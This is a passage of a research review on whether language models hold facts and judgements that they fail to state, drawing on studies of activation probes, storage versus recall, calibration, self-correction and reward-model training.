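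The unsupervised probe was tested on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on nearly all of the datasets, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after correcting for any bias towards one of the two options. A probe trained with the true labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the unsupervised method missed.

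One test in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" bears directly on the training target. The researchers placed a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting a model trained to imitate text to answer that one wrongly too. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of a probe that read the model's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The information was still in the activations when the outputs got worse. Most of the other models resisted the misleading prefix, so this clear example comes from a single model.

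### What a probe may find instead of truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can score perfectly on the formula without tracking truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0 and the score is perfect. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. Which one training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations, and the formula does not ensure that this is truth.

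"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" showed that probes trained without labels often find something other than what the model knows. The researchers had Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, process film reviews, and trained probes to sort the reviews into positive and negative. The probes did well until the researchers added a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews then fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another version, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion of the review from a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead.

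A subtler version described Alice's general outlook but not her opinion of each text. The task was now to sort texts by topic, and her outlook mattered only for texts about companies. On those texts, almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search learned her opinion, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this to the original method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question once subtracting the averages has removed the effect of their different final words. Some other difference may be more prominent.

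The results with Alice are a bigger problem for the claim about the target. A model that predicts human writing has to represent what many different people would say, including people who are wrong. When a probe's answer differs from the model's output, the probe may therefore have found what some other writer would say, rather than a better answer that training kept the model from giving.

Labels help with this, because a random word does not predict which statements are true. But a probe trained on labels can still learn whatever happens to go with correct answers in one dataset. In earlier studies, including one by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes had mixed results on new datasets, with accuracy that fell but stayed above chance. Orgad, Toker and colleagues tested this more widely in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using ten datasets and four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters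 from the Mistral and Llama 3 families. The models answered freely, the researchers marked each answer right or wrong, and the probe had to predict the mark.

The probe worked best when it read the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Each method's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the assistant version of Mistral on trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85 at the answer itself and 0.71 at the last token. The best score using only the model's output probabilities was 0.75. The probe's advantage was smaller for the assistant version of Llama 3, at 0.83 against 0.79.

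Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, and similar results had led others to propose that models contain a universal representation of truth. But when the researchers subtracted the success achievable from output probabilities alone, little or nothing remained. The exceptions were tasks that require similar skills, such as answering different sets of factual questions. A probe's success on trivia is therefore poor evidence that a model contains a general record of what is true that could be read for any subject.

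*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe may tell right answers from wrong ones by detecting a representation of uncertainty, and that a model can recognise a wrong answer without having the right one. For example, Orgad and colleagues found that a probe applied at the end of a trivia question, before Mistral had written anything, predicted with a score of 0.76 whether the model's answer would be right.

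Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. Part of the gain on those questions comes from how the group was defined, because the most common answer is always wrong, so a majority vote scores zero and no other selection method can do worse. On questions that the model usually answered correctly, the probe added little.

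Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth, because training rewards predicting likely tokens. If so, the training target would be at fault. However, their experiments did not change the training.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that applies both to what a model says and to what its activations contain. For a given question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible but incorrect one. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. External scores use only the probabilities of the model's outputs, while internal scores may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

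One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Among the candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo" ranked above the other three wrong answers, but "Volvo Buses" ranked above none, so three of the eight pairs were in the right order.

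| Source of the scores | Pairs in the right order | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe on the activations | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The example also shows that a probe can get a perfect K without giving any answer a high probability. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it rated both correct answers as more likely wrong than right. K was still perfect because the probe rated the incorrect answers lower than both. An assistant that answered only when confident would have abstained.

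The study covered three open models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess and have a single answer. For each question, they took the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more, and another language model marked them. They added the known correct answer for the 64 per cent of questions where the samples did not include it. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

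The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. On average its K was 40 per cent higher, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma. A large relative gap can come from poor external scores as well as from good internal ones, and the gains in accuracy followed a different order. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 22.1 to 25.4 per cent for Llama but only from 22.7 to 23.7 per cent for Gemma, which supposedly had the most hidden knowledge. Average accuracy over the three models rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, a relative gain of 12 per cent.

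For 56 per cent of the questions in the study, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples. When the correct answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9 per cent of all questions. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

The probe's training may have inflated these figures somewhat. Its correct examples were default answers, while its wrong examples came from sampling at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more common. The probe may therefore have learned in part to prefer tidy, typical names, and the added answer was always a tidy name from a database. This preference is unlikely to explain the figures fully, because the wrong candidates included the answers the models were most likely to give, which would be tidy too.

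If the models do hold these facts, changing the reward would do little to bring them out directly, because an answer that does not appear in 1,000 attempts will almost never come up to be rewarded.

The study also gives a rough idea of how much hidden knowledge could contribute. When the list of candidate answers always included the correct one, choosing by the probe gave an average accuracy of 32.0 per cent. Even with this help, the choice was wrong on more than two thirds of the questions, either because the models had not stored the facts or because a linear probe could not read them. Hidden knowledge therefore explains fewer of the errors on these questions than missing and unreadable knowledge combined.

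### Storage and recall in larger models

All the models in these probing studies are small by current standards, and outsiders cannot read the activations of the largest commercial ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues avoided this problem in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026) by studying only the models' behaviour. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The title refers to two kinds of failure, a fact the model never stored and a stored fact it cannot reach.

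One of the facts they tested was that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears and had it continue. In a second storage task, they followed the passage with a question about the bassist's name. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the bassist, in different wordings, and two reversed the direction and asked for the band. The model gave eight responses to each task and passed if more than half of the gradable responses were right. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either storage task, and as recalled if it passed all four recall questions.

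By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately. When they could first write out intermediate reasoning, they failed on 11 to 12 per cent. Missing facts remained common in smaller models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor recalled fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

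Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in one of two attempts with the source passage in view, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds in all four attempts without the passage. If a model had the same chance of passing every task, and its successes were independent, it would still meet the storage definition more often.

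| Chance of passing each task | Facts that count as stored | Facts that count as recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 41% |
| 90% | 99% | 66% |
| 97% | 99.9% | 89% |

In the middle row, a third of the facts appear to be stored but inaccessible, although no task is harder than any other. That is close to what Calderon and colleagues observed. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because a model that misses a fact in one wording will often miss it in another. The true recall problem is therefore larger than zero but probably smaller than the headline figure. GPT-5 failed to recall 17.1 per cent of the facts it had stored when the questions followed the direction of the Wikipedia text.

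Calderon and colleagues conclude that models mostly store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored popular facts and 63.3 per cent of the stored rare ones, a difference of 21 points. The same caution applies to this result, because requiring four passes can magnify a small difference in the chance of passing a single question. If that chance were 96 per cent for popular facts and 89 per cent for rare ones, recall would be about 85 and 63 per cent, while storage would stay above 98 per cent for both.

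A model can also use the source passage to infer an answer it has not stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by discarding facts that were easy to guess and by switching off thinking during the storage test. They also caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. GPT-5 answers only about half of the questions in SimpleQA correctly, and a storage rate of 95 per cent or more on Wikipedia does not establish that it had stored the answers to the other half and failed to recall them.

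Comparing answers with and without thinking gives stronger evidence, because the facts, questions and definitions stay the same. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but not recalled directly, but only 5 to 20 per cent of those they had not stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

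Thinking might help because the model tries a wider variety of answers, infers the fact from others, or recalls the stored fact. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made correct responses more consistent, which counts against greater variety as the main cause. They favour recall over inference because the facts are simple and need no chain of reasoning. This conclusion is less certain, because a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer it. That would produce the same contrast between stored and missing facts.

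### Supplying the first token

People who cannot think of a name sometimes remember it when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried something similar on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Their main results include only answers of at least two tokens, because otherwise the cue would be the whole answer.

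On three sets of English questions, the single token corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of a model's errors, and more than 40 per cent in all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, though far fewer. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the token corrected 47 per cent of the errors and made 4 per cent of the right answers wrong. A random token in the same position lowered accuracy in every model, so the benefit did not come from merely starting the reply.

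A correct first token also gives away part of the answer, as Sok and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known the answer. English tokens often contain several letters, which makes guessing easier. In Russian, where the first token was often a single letter, providing it raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 15.7 points, compared with 23.8 points for the same questions in English.

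To see how many of the corrected errors involved facts that the models held, the researchers sampled 16 reasoned answers to each question without a cue. They counted a question as solved if at least one answer was right, a measure called pass@16. Of the questions whose errors the cue had corrected, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 77 per cent and the 70-billion-parameter one solved 62 per cent. Calderon and colleagues identified stored facts with a different test, which excluded thinking and required most of the graded responses to be right, although Sok and colleagues describe that test as pass@16. A lucky guess was much less likely to pass it than to pass pass@16, where one success in 16 attempts may show only that the question has few plausible answers.

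Their other check tests for guessing more directly. They took questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices, and paired questions with the same type of answer. They gave the model each question with the first token of its own answer in one run and the first token of its partner's answer in another. A question about an Olympic city, for example, might come with the start of "Paris" and then the start of "London". The researchers compared cases where the model had previously given both starts similar probabilities. If the cue worked only by narrowing the options, the model should continue either start with equal confidence.

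The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So the activations that lead to the answer contain some information about the fact beyond its type, but the signal is weak.

A model's knowledge of an answer can be too weak for the model to find that answer unaided. Sok and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama start its answer with each of 36 possible characters and keep the continuation it scored highest. For two thirds of the questions, at least one continuation was correct, but the model usually gave a higher score to the wrong answer it had preferred from the start. The search gained about as much as beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial answers at once.

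### Incentives, computation and retrieval

A model's failure to produce a stored fact supports the claim about the training target only if training favoured some other output. The best available clue to the cause is what it takes to recover the fact. If the model produces it after a change in what the scoring rewards, or in what kind of text the prompt makes likely, with no added information or computation, then the model could already retrieve the fact and the target had favoured a different output. If the model produces it only after longer thinking, it had lacked computation. If it needs a cue that contains part of the answer, its retrieval is limited, even though the fact is stored in its parameters.

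Among these studies, the misleading-prefix experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closest to testing incentives. UnifiedQA gave worse answers when the prefix made wrong answers the likely continuation, but the probe still identified the right ones. A system that imitates text should behave this way if a mis-specified training target is what mainly limits its answers.

The recall failures of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are harder to attribute to a mis-specified target. The prompts asked plainly for the answer, and both pretraining on the Wikipedia passage and right-or-wrong grading reward the right name. Such grading explains why a model guesses after recall has failed, but not why recall failed. Training a model to imitate people does favour falsehood where most people repeat a misconception, and the model may then hold a truth that its target discourages it from stating. Few questions about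 bassists and record labels involve such misconceptions, so these studies could miss that effect even if it is common elsewhere.

When a model recovers a fact by thinking, it already had the ability to do so but had not been able to use it. Calderon and colleagues had switched thinking off themselves, so the failures without it do not reveal a fault in how developers trained the models. An assistant that thinks before it answers already recovers these facts, though this takes extra time and money. The training target would be at fault if, for example, it rewarded short replies so strongly that models stopped thinking too soon, but this experiment did not test that. Developers also had to train models to think usefully, and how much reinforcement learning contributes to that is a separate question.

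If a model can recall a fact only with a cue, that counts as a capability limit when no moderate amount of training would let it recall the fact without one. Some of the 30 questions that the invented model could not answer might involve such facts. Calderon and colleagues hope that training can help, for example by adding questions and answers to the pretraining text. If training on some facts made others easier to recall, the limit would be in optimization, because the old target already ranked the right answers highest.

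More than one of these remedies can often fix the same error, as the overlap between cueing and sampled reasoning shows. In such cases, the diagnosis should be based on the remedy that adds least. If a change of incentive recovers a fact, it does not follow that the fact was out of reach just because a cue would also have recovered it. None of these studies tried all three remedies on the same errors, so they cannot show what share of any one model's recall failures is due to each of the three causes.

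Models hold some information about their own likely errors that a better training target could teach them to use. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, the spread of probability over possible first tokens helped to predict whether the answer would be right, with scores between about 0.6 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. A model can hold this information even when it has no better answer to give. A rule that penalises errors would reward the model for using the information to decide when to abstain.

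## Whether models judge answers better than they write them

The claim that a mis-specified training target is what mainly limits answer quality requires that models both store many facts and can tell good answers from bad ones. A model could store the facts without being able to judge answers. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A large gap would mean that a model often writes worse answers than those it can recognise as good, and a mis-specified target is one possible reason.

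### Recognising a fact and producing it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. The factual gap resembles the difference between recognising a name on a list and remembering it unaided. To answer "Is Paris the capital of France?", a model has to choose between yes and no, while "What is the capital of France?" requires it to find the right word in its whole vocabulary. The computational gap concerns problems such as Sudoku, where checking a finished grid takes less work than filling it in. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems will always be harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. The aesthetic gap concerns qualities that people can recognise but not define or reproduce, such as the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose.

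Davidson and colleagues concentrated on facts, because only for facts can researchers trace both answering and judging to particular training sentences. They had other language models invent 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and write ten sentences stating each one in different words. They then trained eight open models on the sentences, one of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The training included no questions. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. They also asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, in case the models had merely learned to say yes to a familiar word.

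All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. At some points, a model verified them well above chance but produced almost none correctly. Further passes usually closed this gap, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off, higher in the larger models.

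In a final experiment, the researchers rewrote every sentence to give a different answer and continued training the models. The models then produced the new answer, but accepted both it and the old answer as correct. Nothing in the training text had indicated that the old answer was wrong.

The order of learning counts partly against the claim about the training target. The target favoured the right name from the start. The models could recognise a cure before they could name it because they had not yet had enough training, and more training towards the same target usually fixed this. That is a shortfall in optimization, or a capability limit if no more text about the fact exists. The experiment with changed facts fits the claim better. As Davidson and colleagues point out, new information rarely comes with a statement that older information has become false, so a model that imitates it gets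 no practice in rejecting the old answer. This is a fault in the target, because the data's omissions are part of the target, but it affected what the models accepted more than what they wrote.

### The gap in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, so they chose subjects that are written about to different degrees. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family and Google's Gemini 3 family for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers between 2002 and 2024. They also tested whether the models would accept the true figure and reject an altered one. The models could neither produce nor verify the figures with the least coverage. They could verify but not produce figures with more coverage, and they could do both for those with the most.

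When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80 per cent of the time and rejected an altered one 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two judgements are independent, it will accept only the right score in 70 per cent of such disputes (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4 per cent (0.20 × 0.12).

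Gemini 3 Flash did better than GPT-5.4 overall, but not on every fact. When the two disagreed on a figure and one of them was right, it was GPT-5.4 in 15 per cent of cases. When they disagreed about whether to accept a true statement, GPT-5.4 was right in 32 per cent of cases.

Raw accuracy is not a fair way to compare the two abilities, because a model that says yes or no at random will be right half the time, while one that guesses a basketball score will almost always be wrong. To correct for this, we can add the percentage of true statements accepted to the percentage of false ones rejected, and subtract 100. If a model recognises a certain share of the facts and guesses on the rest, this gives the share it recognises, regardless of how often it guesses yes. The table applies the correction to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report for the three subjects, with the models' reasoning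 effort set to low.

| Model | Facts produced (%) | True statements accepted (%) | False statements rejected (%) | Facts recognised, after the correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 34 |

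After the correction, the larger models recognise about as many facts as they produce. Without it, GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, but only because it produced no correct figures and judged statements less accurately than chance. The correction may be too severe, since it assumes that a model either recognises a fact or guesses blindly, and the altered figures were close to the true ones. Even after the correction, a gap remains for the basketball games from around 2013, with 68 per cent of scores recognised and 50 per cent produced. The gap therefore seems real for facts with moderate coverage, but these averages do not show that the leading models recognise many more facts than they can state.

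Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed how many facts any of the models produced. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps recall, but they compared it with no thinking at all. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 accepted more true statements (90 per cent, up from 82) but rejected fewer false ones (61 per cent, down from 64), so part of the change was a greater tendency to accept statements whether or not they were true.

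### How well models judge their own answers

The researchers supplied the statements in these tests, but to improve its own answers, a model has to judge them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and no post-training. Each model first answered questions in trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Answers to which the largest model gave a probability above 50 per cent were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that judging improved faster than writing.

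Without worked examples, the models' probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent and were poorly calibrated, but 20 examples made them reasonably accurate. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers than for short ones. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models better than they judged their own. A model tends to make errors that it also rates as plausible, which limits how many it can catch.

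Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions scored 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. Its ability to make these predictions carried over only partly to other subjects.

Post-training seems to distort this kind of information without destroying it. GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, according to measurements from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in a model they had trained with RLHF, but they could largely correct it on three tests by raising the model's temperature to 2.5. The software divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by the temperature before turning them into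 probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 95 per cent into 76 per cent and leaves their order unchanged. RLHF had therefore made the model overconfident in a fairly uniform way, and its probabilities still carried information about which answers were likely to be right.

Later measurements gave similar results. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration in models trained with DPO. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an average difference of 21 percentage points between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy. Using Gemma 3, a much smaller pretrained model, to adjust GPT-4o's confidence reduced the difference to 7 points.

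These methods work best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to free-text answers. They sampled many answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but the post-trained versions were not reliably well calibrated.

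Nakkiran and colleagues explain the good calibration with an argument like the one Kalai and colleagues use, that a miscalibrated model could lower its pretraining loss with a simple adjustment. Here the adjustment changes the probability of every wording of an answer at once, so the model must be able to predict roughly what it will answer before it starts writing. They prove parts of this argument and support the rest with their measurements.

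The theory also predicts that writing out reasoning should harm calibration, since the model cannot predict which answer the reasoning will reach. The researchers observed this even in base models, so post-training cannot be the only cause of overconfidence. But for short answers, the results support the claim about the training target fairly well. Pretraining rewards calibration and post-training usually does not, and the models lose some calibration while keeping much of the information behind it. Restoring calibration makes a model's confidence more accurate but does not correct its wrong answers.

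### Why judging does not lead to self-correction

If models judged their own answers well, asking them to check and revise those answers should improve them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and that revision sometimes made their results worse.

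A checker that is much better than chance can still make a good model's answers worse, because the model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. For example, if 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, a checker that flags 10 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones will flag 8 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the model then replaces all 8 right answers with wrong ones and corrects 5 of the 10 flagged wrong ones, it ends with 77 right answers.

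*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, found this pattern in five models that do not think before answering. Revision made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70 per cent of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had objected to something correct. Accuracy fell by 2.6 per cent on easy questions but only 1.1 per cent on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to lose.

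West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, go further and argue that models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without being equally able to understand it. Their experiments with text and images support this, although the results varied between tasks. Davidson and colleagues reply that these tasks differ from factual recall and may depend on other mechanisms, but they do not settle why models would judge better than they write on some tasks and worse on others. If models do judge worse than they write on some tasks, the claim about the training target fails for those tasks, because a model that cannot recognise a good answer does not already know what one is.

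Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often check their work along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematical problems and found that once a model had reached a candidate answer, later reflection mostly confirmed it. Training on examples with plenty of reflection raised accuracy by making the first candidate correct more often.

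*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that checking after an answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, and all five fixes were to formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that when models went on to try further solutions, they corrected errors less often, and more often refused to correct an error or only appeared to correct it.

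These results concern checks made after a model has produced a candidate answer. A model may also catch mistakes while working towards its first candidate, and those corrections would count towards its first-try accuracy. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one error in each of a set of simple calculations and found that a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters could sometimes identify the exact step that contained the error.

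Choosing when to check also helps. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a system that interrupts a model when its confidence drops and prompts it to reflect on its reasoning. The model reached the right answer in 66 per cent of interrupted attempts, compared with 35 per cent when the system simply had it rewrite from the last sentence. Both methods gave the model another try, so that alone does not explain the difference. Overall accuracy was 83.3 per cent with reflection and 76.7 per cent with rewriting. Judging by these percentages, the test probably had 30 problems, in which case the two methods differed by only two problems.

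A mis-specified target does not easily explain why models seldom correct themselves. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that corrects its first answer receives the same reward as one that was right from the start, so the target does not discourage correction. Poor judgement or incomplete training seems more likely. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) offers some evidence for incomplete training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on a rule-discovery task to reduce their tendency to look only for confirming evidence, then tested them on hard mathematical problems. The training seemed to help the models revise wrong answers, although some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also told the models when an answer was wrong, whereas a model checking its own work has to discover this itself.

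### Why a separate judge can help

Developers can use the difference between judging and writing even if the assistant cannot. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why training through a reward model, as in RLHF, usually gives better results than DPO, which skips that step. The reward model cannot contain any information about people's preferences that was not in the preference data. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same assistant if reward models and assistants can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best fit in each case.

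In practice, the routes led to different results. Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models to summarise posts by both routes, starting from the same model and preference data. Both routes used DPO as the training algorithm, so that the algorithm could not explain the difference. On the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst as a new pair. When GPT-4o compared the results, summaries from the longer route won 10 to 12 percentage points more often than those from direct training, whether the researchers used all or a small part of the preference data. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage hardly improved the summaries, so the benefit did not come simply from having more training examples.

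Their explanation is that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, and neural networks need fewer examples to learn something simpler. They compare this with a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning to walk the maze from examples requires seeing the right direction at every point. Once training has found a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to search among the ways of writing that would satisfy such a judge, while direct training has to search among all possible ways of writing.

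In support of this, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the writer picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size. They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if judging became as complicated as writing. When they limited summaries to two words, the longer route gained at most about 1 point. It gained nothing when they instead scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words appear in the same order as in a summary written by a person. A judge would then have to know that person's summary, and a model that knew it could copy it out.

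Part of the explanation is disputed. A model trained with DPO can also judge answers, using the probability it gives each answer as a score, but it is usually less accurate than a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because learning the score amounts to learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that it does not. In an experiment, models of this kind learned to check closed paths that visit every point of a network once, although they could not produce such paths. Something else must make these judges less accurate, but this does not cast doubt on the measured advantage of the longer training route.

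Both methods used the same preference data, so the better summaries came from a better way of turning those preferences into behaviour. A poorly chosen target would have limited both methods, so direct training fell short because of its optimization rather than its target.

### Open-ended answers

Most of these experiments used questions with a known answer. The summaries are an exception, but GPT-4o decided which were better, so the result depends on how good its judgement was. A stronger test for advice or essays would have a model and experts in the field rank the same answers, then compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. None of these studies did this. Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work in which models preferred stronger models' writing to their own but could not match it. This suggests that models can recognise some quality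 they cannot produce, but they may have responded to polish that an expert would ignore.

Experts may also have no shared ranking for a model to match. Swamy and colleagues note that when raters disagree, their combined preferences often form a cycle. Suppose one expert ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot agree with all three majorities.

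## Experiments that change what the model is trained to aim at

Researchers can test more directly how much a better training target would help by training the same model towards two different targets and comparing the answers. Tests of stored facts and judgement cannot show this because they leave the model's training unchanged. The comparison is less useful if the two runs also differ in other ways, especially in the amount of training or the information each target supplies.

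### What InstructGPT left open

The best-known comparison of this kind is between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the far larger GPT-3, although the smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues turned the largest GPT-3 into InstructGPT with less than 2 per cent of the computation used for pretraining, so the improvement counts as elicitation under most interpretations of "moderate" training.

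But the training data changed along with the target. The contractors' answers and rankings contained information that GPT-3 had never had, so the model could have improved even if the old target was sound. The test prompts also favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models and phrased them as instructions. But the results hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

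Another comparison in the InstructGPT paper shows that extra training alone does not explain the gain. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The kind of task in the examples seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

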